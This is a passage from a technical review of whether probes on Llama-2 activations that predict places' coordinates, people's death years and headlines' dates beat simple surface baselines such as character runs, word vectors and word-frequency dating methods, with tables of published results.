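Most measurements concern living people. AlNuaimi and colleagues asked their 12 models for the Florida voters' birth years. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was off by 15.0 years on average. Always answering 1970, the average year, gives an error of 16.2 years, and GPT-4o did slightly worse. The models favoured round years such as 1900 and 1990. Gemma 2 mostly answered 1900, which produced an error of 70 years.

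The names contain more information than these figures suggest. Claude's guesses were 10.7 years too recent on average, and a regression fitted to labelled names would have removed that bias. A trained predictor could also use birth records directly. *Explore Spatiotemporal and Demographic Characteristics of Human Mobility via Twitter* (2015) describes a simple version that looks up a user's first name in US Social Security Administration records and picks the most probable of three age groups.

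*Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness for social media accounts. Given only the username and display name, a model chose the right age group for 35% of users, with an average error of about 10 years, but the right gender for 94%.

A living adult's birth year is hard to infer from their name, because all living adults were born within a few decades and many names stayed in use throughout. The historical figures span almost three thousand years and many languages, so even rough clues in their names are more useful for dating them. A probe on only the averaged token embeddings of their names explains about half of the variance in year of death.

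## How much do digits and period words reveal about the date of a headline or title?

A person's name rarely hints at more than an era, but a headline can contain the year it was printed. The title of a film or book can also contain a year, though it is not always the publication or release date that the probe has to predict.

### Clues in a headline

Written years are the most explicit clue, but Llama-2 receives them one digit at a time, so a bag-of-tokens predictor can misdate them. A predictor that dates headlines containing "2010" to "2019" perfectly must score each digit one year higher than the next lower digit, because these years differ only in the last digit. It would then date "2020" to 2011, because the digits of both years add up to 4. Adding columns for pairs of adjacent tokens would prevent the error.

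Numbered events also identify a year, but less directly. Super Bowl XLVIII took place in February 2014, and the 113th Congress sat from 2013 to 2015.

The names of office-holders cover longer periods. "President Obama" points to a date before 20 January 2017 and "President Trump" to a later one. If headlines were spread evenly over 2010 to 2020, a predictor given only which of the two was in office would have an R² of 3a(1 − a), where a is the share of the period before the handover. With a = 0.64, that is 0.69, above the Llama-2-7B probe's 0.564. But many headlines don't name a president. If a quarter of them did, and the predictor used the average date for the rest, R² would be about 0.17. "Trump" without the title is a less reliable sign of the date, since he was in the news throughout the 2016 campaign.

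Some words, like "lockdown" or "Brexit", suggest a period because they are tied to its events. Others, like "Olympics", return at intervals and narrow the date to several separate years. Changes of style are weaker clues. Many American newspapers switched from "Kiev" to "Kyiv" in 2019, so the spelling helps to date a headline that mentions the city, whatever event it reports.

Period words differ between kinds of news. When Gurnee and Tegmark left one type of headline out of the training data (presumably one news desk at a time), the error for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.199 to 0.289, where random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a whole year had made almost no difference. The probe may have partly learned which words date a foreign story and been unable to apply them to an obituary, but an uneven spread of the desks over the decade could also have raised the error.

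### Publication dates and the dates in the text

*Improving Temporal Language Models For Determining Time of Non-Timestamped Documents* (Kanhabua and Nørvåg, 2008) distinguishes a document's creation date from the period it is about. Its example is a document from 2002 about the Viking Age. The two dates are usually close together in news headlines, except in those for obituaries and anniversary stories.

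In titles, a year more often refers to the setting, as in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That year can be later than the release, as with George Orwell's *1984*, published in 1949 (just too early for Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset), and Prince's "1999", released in 1982. It can also be earlier, as with the war film *1917*, which came out in 2019. Because the errors go in both directions, a regression can't correct them by adding or subtracting a constant. Sometimes the title does give the release year, as with *Dracula 2000* and the 1984 film of Orwell's novel.

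### Dating a text by its word frequencies

Researchers in information retrieval were building predictors of date from words long before anyone probed a large language model. They wanted to date web pages and archived documents that had no reliable timestamp. De Jong, Rode and Hiemstra (2005), in *Temporal Language Models for the Disclosure of Historical Text*, introduced the method that most later work starts from. It divides a collection of dated texts into periods, measures how often each word occurs in each period, and gives a new text a score for every period:

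score(text, period) = Σ P(w | text) × log( P(w | period) / P(w | corpus) )

This formula, called the normalised log-likelihood ratio, sums over the distinct words in the text. P(w | text) is the word's share of the text, P(w | period) is its share of all the words from that period, and P(w | corpus) is its share of the whole collection. A word that is more common in the period than in the collection adds to the score, and a word that is rarer subtracts from it. The text gets the date of the period with the highest score.

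The headline "Governor Orders Masks in Schools" and the word frequencies below are invented for this example. The logarithms are natural.

| Word | Per million words, all years | 2015 | 2020 | Log ratio, 2015 | Log ratio, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| governor | 200 | 200 | 300 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| orders | 100 | 90 | 160 | −0.11 | 0.47 |
| masks | 30 | 5 | 240 | −1.79 | 2.08 |
| in | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
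| schools | 150 | 165 | 210 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Each word makes up a fifth of the headline, so the score is the average of the log ratios, which is −0.36 for 2015 and 0.66 for 2020. The method picks 2020, and "masks" contributes nearly two thirds of that year's score.

The score is an average of fixed values for the words, so the method is a bag-of-words predictor of the same form as a probe on averaged token embeddings. Unlike the probe, it gets these values from word counts instead of a fitted regression. It also gives each word a separate value for each period, so a word like "Olympics" can raise the scores of several years without raising those in between.

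If a word never occurs in a period's training texts, its ratio is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, so one missing word would rule the period out. Smoothing prevents this by mixing in a little of the word's frequency in the whole collection. Kanhabua and Nørvåg also fill gaps for recurring words. If "Olympic Games" appears in the texts from 1996 and 2004 but not in those from 2000, they use the lower of its 1996 and 2004 frequencies for 2000.

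They also weight each word by how unevenly it is spread over the periods. If pⱼ is the share of a word's occurrences that fall in period j and there are N periods, its weight is

1 + (1 / log N) × Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

A word's weight ranges from 0, if it is spread evenly over all periods, to 1, if it occurs in only one. Over the eleven years from 2010 to 2020, a phrase that occurred equally often in 2010, 2014 and 2018 and in no other year would have a weight of 0.54. "World Cup" might roughly follow this pattern.

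### What the words around a year add

Chambers (2012), in *Labeling Documents with Timestamps*, tested the formula on full *New York Times* articles from ten years between 1995 and 2006. More than 10% of the articles in the collection were copies or near copies of others. To avoid having copies of the same article in both the training and test data, Chambers tested on articles from June and August and trained on articles from other months. The training set had 725,468 articles and the test set 113,000, with the same number from each year, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

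| Method | Correct year, all articles | Correct year, articles that mention a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood ratio | 24.1% | not reported |
| The same, with selected words only | 29.1% | not reported |
| Trained classifier on single words | 45.1% | 46.1% |
| Adding time expressions and names | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| Adding constraints from each year mentioned | 53.4% | 57.7% |

The 2005 log-likelihood ratio formula and the trained classifier both used single lower-case words, but the classifier was right almost twice as often. Using only the formula as a surface baseline would therefore badly underestimate how much the words reveal. Kanhabua and Nørvåg's weighting did not help when Chambers tried it.

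About 60% of the articles mention a year, but the classifier that used single words did barely better on them than on the rest, perhaps because a year on its own is ambiguous. Chambers gives the example of an article about a planetarium "which does not officially open until February 2000". The article dates from 1999, as the wording suggests, but a classifier that receives only the word "2000" could easily choose 2000.

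Chambers therefore trained a second classifier on the words around each year mentioned. It estimates whether that year is before, the same as or after the year of publication. A generic marker replaces the number, so that what the classifier learns from "until 2000" also applies to "until 2003". It was right for 92% of the years mentioned, but years that matched the year of publication were the hardest, and it recognised only 57% of them. Each estimate makes some publication years more likely and others less likely. Chambers combined the resulting probabilities with those of the first classifier, using a weight of 0.65 for the second classifier and 0.35 for the first.

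Later systems were more accurate. NeuralDater, a neural network from 2018, found the right year for 64.1% and 58.9% of the articles in two other news collections, compared with 52.5% and 42.3% for Chambers' method, according to NLP-progress, a website that collects benchmark results. But all these systems used whole articles, and a headline has far fewer words and seldom includes a clause like the one about the planetarium.

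### Dating headlines

Pokrywka and Graliński (2022), in *Temporal Language Modeling for Short Text Document Classification with Transformers*, come closest to a surface baseline for headlines. They used 1.48 million *Irish Times* headlines from 1996 to 2019, averaging 7.1 words, and trained on 80% of them. Their predictors included a regression on TF-IDF word weights, the 2019 language model RoBERTa with all its weights fine-tuned for the task, and a model with RoBERTa's architecture that started from random weights and was trained only on the headlines. They repeated the test on tweets from 80 days in 2009. The R² values in the table are calculated from the errors they report.

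| Predictor | Root-mean-square error, headlines | R², headlines | R², tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average date | 6.76 years | 0 | 0 |
| Regression on word weights | 5.32 years | 0.38 | −0.11 |
| RoBERTa, pretrained | 4.54 years | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa, random start | 4.51 years | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The words of a short headline thus account for more than a third of the variance in its date, even when each word has one fixed score. Some of this comes from the headline's section rather than from events, because the mix of news, sport and opinion in the collection changed over the years. No method did much better than guessing on the tweets, which are all from the same few months.

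The randomly initialized network did just as well as RoBERTa. With this many labelled headlines, RoBERTa's lead over the word weights therefore evidently came from combining words in ways that a fixed score for each word doesn't allow, rather than from knowledge about the world. A probe that beats a linear bag of words may have the same advantage, because its input comes from a network that has already combined the words.

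Newer models can recognise the news itself. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o sets of about nine front-page *Wall Street Journal* headlines, each set from a single day, and asked for the date. For days before October 2023, when the model's training data ended, it named the right year 98.5% of the time, the right month 90.4% and the exact day 47.0%. For later days, the figures were 28.8%, 20.7% and 7.9%. The later headlines must still have contained usable clues, because a randomly chosen day would almost never be right, although Lopez-Lira and colleagues call these results essentially random guessing. The drop also overstates the role of memory somewhat if the model tends to choose dates from the period it knows.

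### Hiding the names and dates

Lopez-Lira and colleagues were concerned with look-ahead bias. A model asked to predict share prices from old news may have been trained on text that reveals what happened next. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that training data often contain both the original news and later articles about the market's reaction. Researchers commonly mask names and dates to reduce this bias. They then have to check whether the model can still identify the text, and these checks also measure how many clues to the date remain.

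Lopez-Lira and colleagues ran such a check by giving GPT-4o sets of at least ten headlines, each set about one company and from one month, with and without masking.

| Headlines about one company | Period | Average error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | Before the cutoff | 3.9 months | Month and year: 76.7% |
| Unmasked | After the cutoff | 1.5 months | Month and year: 57.9% |
| Masked | Before the cutoff | 55 months | Year: 19.7% |
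| Masked | After the cutoff | 15 months | Year: 15.8% |

The second row covers events after GPT-4o's cutoff, which it can't have read about. It still named the right month for 58% of the unmasked sets, so these headlines probably often state a date or a financial quarter. Masking removed most of the accuracy. The model found the right year for half the masked sets from January 2022 to September 2023, but it would do well on those just by favouring recent dates.

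Longer texts are harder to disguise. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also masked the names, places, numbers and dates in transcripts of companies' earnings calls from 2006 to 2023. GPT-4o found the right year for 45% of the calls by large companies and 33% of those by small ones, against about 6% for random guessing. For Apple it was right 96% of the time. It correctly dated a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen to the first quarter of 2018. The masked text still mentioned a "change in the tax laws", which fits the American tax reform of December 2017.

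A seminar abstract on the Universidad de Chile website describes a more thorough form of masking called "entity neutering", in which one language model masks and paraphrases an article until another no longer recognises the company. Across more than 500,000 news articles treated this way, models identified the company no more often than chance. This result concerns the company, not the date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a version of the method on their transcripts.

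Masking can also remove information the task needs, as *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) warns. In the headline about the pilgrims, a program that masks names would hide "Mecca" and perhaps "Hajj" but leave "Socially Distanced", which is not a name. The headline would keep its best clue to the year but no longer identify the event. A lower probe score after masking could therefore come from losing either date clues or information about the event.

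*Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) replaces identifying details with similar ones from another text. Doing this with headlines from different years would produce conflict items, in which the names suggest one date and the remaining words another.

Removing only the dates does little to hide the period when the input is rich in other detail. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the newer model gpt-6-luna undated summaries of prices, economic policy and front-page news for each of 147 months. It named the exact month in 81% of queries and came within a month for 99% of the months. The two exceptions, August and September 2026, were the last in the series, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's training data ended before then. Even so, they found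 no sign that their simulation of consumer confidence, which ran on the same model, drew on the model's memory of past confidence values, so a model may be able to date a text without using the date in its answers.

### Ordering texts along a direction

Feuerstein and colleagues' rankings of speeches and newspaper articles also depend on how the wording of texts changes over time. They pair early texts with late ones and add up the differences between their vectors p to get a direction, d = Σ(pₗₐₜₑ − pₑₐᵣₗᵧ). A text's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d. The scores for the speeches were unstable with only one pair, and the researchers recommend using at least three pairs.

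The τ of 0.79 for all the speeches came from a model by Voyage AI. OpenAI's older ada-002 reached only 0.59, so low that it must have put some speeches by different presidents in the wrong order. Ada-002 did better on speeches from a single party, with 0.80 for Democrats and 0.72 for Republicans, perhaps because the parties' differences in language interfere with the direction when the speeches are mixed.

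For the daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, Feuerstein and colleagues also used randomly chosen days to define the direction. The ranking was much better when they sorted these days into an earlier and a later half than when they left them unsorted. So the order of the dates matters, and the signal doesn't depend on the first and last days of the collection. The ranking was also better over longer stretches of time, and when the defining days were close to the days being ranked.

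A drift in topics would also explain why the direction did not work beyond the dates used to define it. Pandemic words can separate 2020 from 2022, but they don't help order 2024 and 2025. The signal that remained after masking could come from words that were not masked, such as "Socially Distanced".

Feuerstein and colleagues also tried dating books from their titles with and without the author's name. They report that such added context improved accuracy, but give no figures. This would be expected if the creator's name is a strong clue in the artworks.

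### Why the full stop matters

Gurnee and Tegmark's probe predicted a headline's date better from a full stop added after the headline than from its last word. Like "County" in the place names, the full stop starts as the same vector every time, so whatever a probe finds there came from the earlier words. The headline about the pilgrims ends in "Hajj", so the activation at its last word starts as the vector for the final token of a word that appears in the news every year.

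This affects any comparison with a surface baseline. A bag of words uses every word in the headline equally, while a probe on the last word depends on how much information the network has moved to that position. If the bag of words did better, the network might still have the date information at another token. The improvement at the full stop shows that this can happen. A fairer comparison would set the bag of words against a probe on the full stop or on the average of the headline's activations, and the last-word probe against a last-token lookup.

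The improvement doesn't show that the network recognises the event, either. Attention could collect "Socially" and "Distanced" at the full stop, where a linear probe can use them to predict the date. If so, a bag-of-words model should predict the date about as well.

Gurnee and Tegmark report no bag-of-words score for their headlines or artworks, and later work appears to contain none either. For the artworks, the nearest result is Garg's R² of 0.16 from short runs of characters. The split by creator would limit a bag of words too, because the full name of an artist in the test set never occurs in training. For the headlines, the nearest comparison is the 0.38 from the *Irish Times*. That regression was trained on about forty times as many headlines as the whole *New York Times* dataset contains, which would favour it, but it also had to date sports reports and opinion pieces, which Gurnee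 and Tegmark left out.

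## How much of the reported accuracy do the cheap predictors reproduce?

Two researchers have scored simple predictors on Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets with the original train-test split. Barenholtz fitted ridge probes to token embeddings and static word vectors for the world places and the historical figures. Garg predicted the labels of all six datasets from runs of characters. Garg's paper and the latest version of Barenholtz's both date from 6 October 2026, and neither cites the other.

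### Token embeddings and word vectors

The table shows Barenholtz's results for the 6,690 places and 7,316 people in the test set whose names contain at least one word in GloVe's vocabulary. The rows for input embeddings give results for probes on the token vectors before any layer has combined them. The last two columns give the correlation between predicted and true values within a single country or century.

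| Predictor | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, last token's input embedding | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average of all input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
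| Pythia-2.8B, last token's input embedding | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average of all input embeddings | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.05 |
| fastText word vectors (scored on all names they cover) | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.57 | – | – |
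| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 | – | – |

For Llama-2-7B, the averaged embeddings reach 60% of the best layer's R² for latitude, 68% for longitude and 67% for year of death. The last token alone reaches 56%, 64% and 40%.

The earlier tokens therefore help much more with dating people than with locating places. Place names often end in an informative token, such as the one for "County" or "station". Some may end in a state, if Barenholtz used the order "Dallas County, Iowa". A person's name usually ends in a piece of the surname, after clues such as "of" or an old-fashioned given name.

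The averaged embeddings of Llama-2 and Pythia score almost the same, although the two networks have different tokenizers and learned their embeddings separately. This score therefore seems to depend much more on the names than on the network. But the scores of their best layers differ by 0.12 for latitude, so the extra accuracy comes from each network's processing after the embedding step.

Barenholtz also tested whether the language models' lead over word vectors could be due to chance. Llama-2-7B beats GloVe by 0.28 to 0.41, depending on the label, and Pythia-2.8B beats it by 0.21 to 0.29. He computed 95% intervals by resampling whole countries or centuries, and all of them exclude zero. The averaged embeddings cover every token in a name and still score 0.26 to 0.35 below Llama-2's best layer, so access to the whole name does not explain the lead either.

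### Why the ratio is not a share of knowledge

The 60% is a ratio of R² values. It is a poor measure of how much of Llama-2's geographical knowledge is visible on the surface of the names, because it indicates little about how much the prediction errors differ. The averaged embeddings leave 47% of the variance in latitude unexplained, and the best layer leaves 12%. Root-mean-square error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so the embeddings' error is √(0.47/0.12), or about twice, the best layer's. Median distances differ even more. On places with an entry in a set of Wikipedia-based vectors, GloVe has 54% of Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude and 61% for longitude, but its median error is 3,480 kilometres, compared with 758 for Llama-2-7B.

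The ratio also depends on the network, even when the names stay the same. The averaged embeddings reach 68%, 76% and 74% of the score from Pythia-2.8B's best layer. These figures are higher than those for Llama-2 only because Pythia's probe is worse. Both networks are from 2023, and a newer one with a better probe score would have a lower ratio on the same names.

Changing which place names are tested can have an even larger effect. On the harder places, those without a Wikipedia-based vector, GloVe's R² for longitude drops from 0.55 to 0.28 and Llama-2-7B's from 0.90 to 0.71, so the ratio of GloVe's R² to Llama-2-7B's falls from 61% to 39%. If this ratio measured how much of Llama-2's accuracy doesn't depend on real knowledge, the drop would mean that Llama-2 relies more on real knowledge for the places it locates less well.

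Finally, the ratio doesn't show whether the two predictors succeed for the same reason. Adding static word vectors to the activations raises R² by at most 0.01, so the activations already contain nearly all the useful information in the word vectors. But the network may still have computed many of the locations in another way.

### Countries and centuries

Simple predictors score high largely because the labels vary much more between countries or centuries than within them. The country alone explains 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, and the century explains nearly all of the variance in year of death. Barenholtz calls a predictor an "oracle" if it is given the true country or century, because it doesn't have to infer it.

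For the historical figures, an oracle given only whether someone died before 500, between 500 and 1400, or after 1400 reaches an R² of 0.80, slightly more than Llama-2-7B's 0.78. The best word vectors in the table reach only 0.57, so they evidently do not sort people reliably even into these three eras.

The within-country correlations in the table measure what remains after this coarse sorting. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates of its places, then correlated the two. Llama-2-7B has correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, well above GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05 but too low for an accurate map. Within centuries, no predictor exceeds 0.12. He scored fastText only on the places and people with Wikipedia-based vectors, which are a slightly easier set. Its correlations are 0.12 for latitude and 0.08 for longitude within countries, and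 0.07 within centuries.

These differences barely affect R². A correlation of 0.35 can account for at most 0.35², or 12%, of the variance within countries. Only 4% of the variance in latitude is within countries, so ordering the places inside each country can add only about 0.005 to R². A network that placed every town correctly relative to its neighbours would gain at most 0.04 in R² over one that identified only the countries.

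Most of the language models' lead over the word vectors therefore comes from choosing the right country. Within continents, the correlation for latitude is 0.33 for GloVe, 0.64 for Pythia-2.8B, 0.80 for Llama-2-7B and 0.92 for the country oracle. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed everything the probe had inferred about positions within countries, yet it raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The same step with centuries raised the score for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. Putting items in the wrong group had reduced the probe's accuracy far more than its ordering within groups had improved it.

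However, coarse information is not always surface information. The spelling of "Calgary" does not indicate that the city is in Canada, so the oracle results do not show where the network got the information about the country.

The low within-country correlations are also partly due to how the probe is trained. In a ridge regression trained on the whole world, putting Ohio's towns in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the total error. When Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe on US places alone, it explained 80% of the variance in the places' coordinates from Llama-2-7B's activations. Some of that comes from ZIP codes and other markers, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the within-country correlations, but the activations probably contain more information about positions inside a country than the world probe extracts.

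### How superficial are these baselines?

Llama-2 learned its input embeddings from text, so the 0.53 for latitude may reflect word associations as well as token identity. GloVe and Word2Vec embeddings consist entirely of word associations.

Barenholtz looked for the associations that a probe on GloVe could be using. For nearly 16,000 frequent words, he measured how similar each was to the name of every place, and whether that similarity rose or fell with latitude or longitude. He excluded a list of country names, nationalities and other geographic terms. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". Similarity to some of these words correlates with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. He chose the most extreme words from a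 large vocabulary, so the list illustrates the kind of information available but does not show which words the probe relied on.

In a second, more direct test, Barenholtz removed from each place's vector the 20 directions in GloVe that best capture country names, then refitted the probe. R² for latitude fell by 0.095, compared with 0.032 when he removed directions for random words of similar frequency. Removing directions for compass words made no more difference than removing those for random words. So closeness to country names in GloVe helps the probe, but it accounts for only a small part of the score.

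Pretrained word vectors can reproduce much of a probe's accuracy, but this doesn't show that the strings alone would. Only a predictor without any pretrained vectors can show that.

### Spelling alone on all six datasets

Garg's predictor is of this kind. He tried several ways of predicting the label from the counts of character runs: a ridge regression, two versions of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and a small neural network. He chose the best one using a validation set taken from the training items, then scored it once on the test items. He also confirmed that his strings matched those given to Llama-2 for all 186,669 entries, including rearranged names such as "Iowa's Dallas County".

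He calls the distance from this floor to a perfect score the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

(R² of probe − floor) / (1 − floor)

The percentages in the third and fourth columns are simple ratios of his floors to the published probe scores.

| Dataset | Floor from character runs (95% interval) | Share of the 7B probe's R² | Share of the 70B probe's R² | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B |
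|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 69% | 67% | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 (0.44–0.48) | 58% | 53% | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 (0.29–0.37) | 151% | 92% | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59–0.62) | 76% | 72% | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Artworks | 0.16 (0.05–0.28) | 20% | 18% | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43–0.47) | 80% | 60% | 0.21 / 0.54 |

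The conclusion from the first row depends on the choice of measure. The spelling of the world's place names reproduces 69% of the Llama-2-7B probe's R², which suggests that spelling could account for most of the probe's accuracy. But the probe also recovers 70% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained, which suggests that it captures much more than spelling.

The share of headroom is also approximate. Garg could not determine how well the best possible predictor would do, so he assumed it would be perfect, which makes the networks look worse. His floors are low estimates, which makes the networks look better.

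Character runs did better than averaged input embeddings for both world places and historical figures. They scored 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death, while the embeddings scored about 0.57 (averaged over the two coordinates) and 0.52. The tests were not identical. Barenholtz scored only names with a GloVe word and used only ridge regression, whereas Garg scored all the test items and could choose a nonlinear predictor. Still, a predictor with no access to outside text did at least as well as embeddings trained on enormous amounts of it, so the averaged embeddings' score need not depend on word associations at all.

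US names carry less information, but a floor of 0.46 is still substantial. ZIP codes and state names inside longer names probably contribute to it. Garg gives no separate scores for ZIP codes, cities and colleges, so we can't tell whether spelling helps much with an ordinary town.

New York is the only dataset where spelling beats a language model. Llama-2-7B scores 0.22, below the entire interval for the spelling floor, and Llama-2-70B scores 0.36, within it. This can happen because the probe reads only the last token, and the model may not have carried a borough's name or a street number forward to that token in a usable form. Gurnee and Tegmark's more flexible, nonlinear probe did not help, scoring 0.20 on the 7B model and 0.31 on the 70B.

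Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model had its biggest relative advantage on New York, and suggested that larger models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. Garg replies that a larger model might just make better use of boroughs and numbers in the names. Because both scores are at or below the floor, the published numbers support neither explanation.

The floor for artworks is probably low because the data are split by creator, which limits what character runs can learn from names. The large gap between 0.16 and 0.79 is good evidence that the network contributes information from its training, but much of that information could be about creators rather than individual songs or books. Giving a predictor the average release year of each creator's other works would show how accurate it can be from creator information alone, but nobody appears to have tried this.

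For headlines, the floor is 0.45, measured on the same *New York Times* headlines as the probe scores. This is higher than the 0.38 that Pokrywka and Graliński's word weights reached on the *Irish Times*. Llama-2-7B's linear probe scores 0.56, not far above the floor, and its nonlinear probe scores 0.47, no higher than the upper end of the floor's interval. Llama-2-70B scores 0.75, well above the floor. Garg did not compare the floor with a probe on a full stop after the headline, which would have been a fairer test of the networks.

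He also applied the method to probing studies on other subjects. Other researchers had trained probes to read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations, with accuracies from 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. In another study, probes trained to distinguish true from false statements about cities were tested on negated statements about translations. They scored 0.96 to 0.99, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.50, which is chance. Most of the datasets on space and time lie between these extremes.

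### Smaller and older models

Researchers compared language models with static word vectors on geography before Llama-2 existed. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) used representations from Word2Vec, GPT-2, and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They gave the contextual models short sentences such as "She moved to X" and averaged the activations of the last four layers.

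Their score was the proportion by which a probe reduced the average error in kilometres, compared with a probe trained on randomly permuted coordinates.

| Model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.498 | 0.666 |
| BERT, base | 0.454 | 0.479 |
| BERT, large | 0.555 | 0.585 |
| GPT-2 | 0.364 | 0.424 |
| RoBERTa, base | 0.398 | 0.466 |
| RoBERTa, large | 0.466 | 0.517 |

Only the large BERT beat Word2Vec with a linear probe, and no model beat it with a nonlinear probe. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the contextual models were not significantly better and that all of them had learned only limited geography, with average errors of 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. The comparison favoured Word2Vec in one respect, because it was trained on 150 billion words of news, by their figures, while BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

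Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak result to the size of the models in that study, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. The later results partly support this explanation, because Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B clearly beat averaged word vectors. But the cities were all well-known places with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the probes and scores were different, and Llama-2 was trained on far more text, so model size is not the only thing that changed.

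In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran the world places through many small and medium models, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and BERT. Probe scores rose steadily with model size within nearly every family, and even tiny models produced a recognisable map. Errors were lower in countries whose names occurred more often in a sample of Pythia's training data, but the correlation was mild.

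Godey and colleagues also tested whether larger models did better only because their activations have more numbers. They joined each activation to a copy of itself, and the scores got slightly worse. But a linear probe can't make any new predictions from duplicated columns, so this test could not have detected the problem. Barenholtz ran a better check by reducing every activation to 300 numbers, and Llama-2 kept nearly all of its lead. Godey and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the spelling of the names, so their rising curves do not show at what size a model begins to outperform one.

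### Comparisons nobody has published

The table lists the available R² values for each kind of baseline on the six datasets. A dash means no result appears to exist.

| Baseline | World places | Historical figures | US places | New York | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character runs | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Averaged input embeddings, Llama-2-7B (latitude / longitude for places) | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.52 | – | – | – | – |
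| Best static word vectors in the first table | 0.59 | 0.57 | – | – | – | – |
| One column per token | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Guessed language or nationality of the name | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The empty row for separate token columns matters most for interpreting Barenholtz's numbers. If a ridge regression on Llama-2's tokens, without their embeddings, matched the averaged embeddings' latitude score of about 0.53, associations would not be needed to explain that score.

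A predictor that uses the guessed language of a name would be most informative for the world places and the historical figures. It would show how much of the 0.61 and 0.60 comes from recognising, say, a Polish or a Latin name, and how much from words such as "County" and "of". It would probably be of little use for the US or New York, where most names are in English.

The other four datasets have no word-vector scores, and the gap between the spelling floor and the network is wide. Llama-2-7B scores 0.34 above the floor on US places and 0.63 above it on artworks, and no measurement shows how much of either difference word associations could account for. Testing this on headlines would require word vectors trained on text up to at least 2020.

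## Which tests separate surface cues from knowledge of the place or event?

Llama-2-7B's probes score above the spelling floor on every dataset except New York. The size of the gap doesn't show whether the extra accuracy comes from word associations, knowledge of the particular place, or better use of the same letters. Researchers have looked for the source by changing the names, leaving whole regions out of the training data, subtracting parts of the activations, and altering activations while the network runs.

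### Capitals and random words

Gurnee and Tegmark changed their strings in two ways. They put ten random tokens in front of each name, a different ten for every entry, and for some datasets they wrote the names entirely in capitals. Both changes lowered the probe scores, and Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised that the random tokens lowered them more.

The random tokens leave the name intact, so a predictor that uses only the name would score exactly as before. The activation at the last token must therefore be more than a tally of the name's tokens. But the test doesn't show which step the random tokens disrupt. They could interfere with recalling where Fenway Park is, or only with carrying "Fenway" forward to the last token.

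Writing a name in capitals usually changes how the tokenizer splits it. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that this interferes with the early step where the network joins the pieces into a known name. If so, part of the normal score depends on recognising the name. But a bag-of-tokens predictor could also lose accuracy, because the new pieces may be shorter and less informative. Gurnee and Tegmark report no baseline on the capitalised strings, so the drop in accuracy fits either explanation.

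### Leaving out a country or a continent

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the network represents only a place's country by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data and then using the probe to predict the locations of places in that country. They did the same with states, boroughs and periods. The table gives the average proximity error, which is the share of predictions that are closer to an entry's true position than the prediction for that entry. Random guessing would give 0.5.

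| Dataset | Group left out | Llama-2-7B, group included / left out | Llama-2-70B, group included / left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 / 0.170 | 0.071 / 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 / 0.192 | 0.121 / 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 / 0.473 | 0.262 / 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 / 0.133 | 0.115 / 0.119 |
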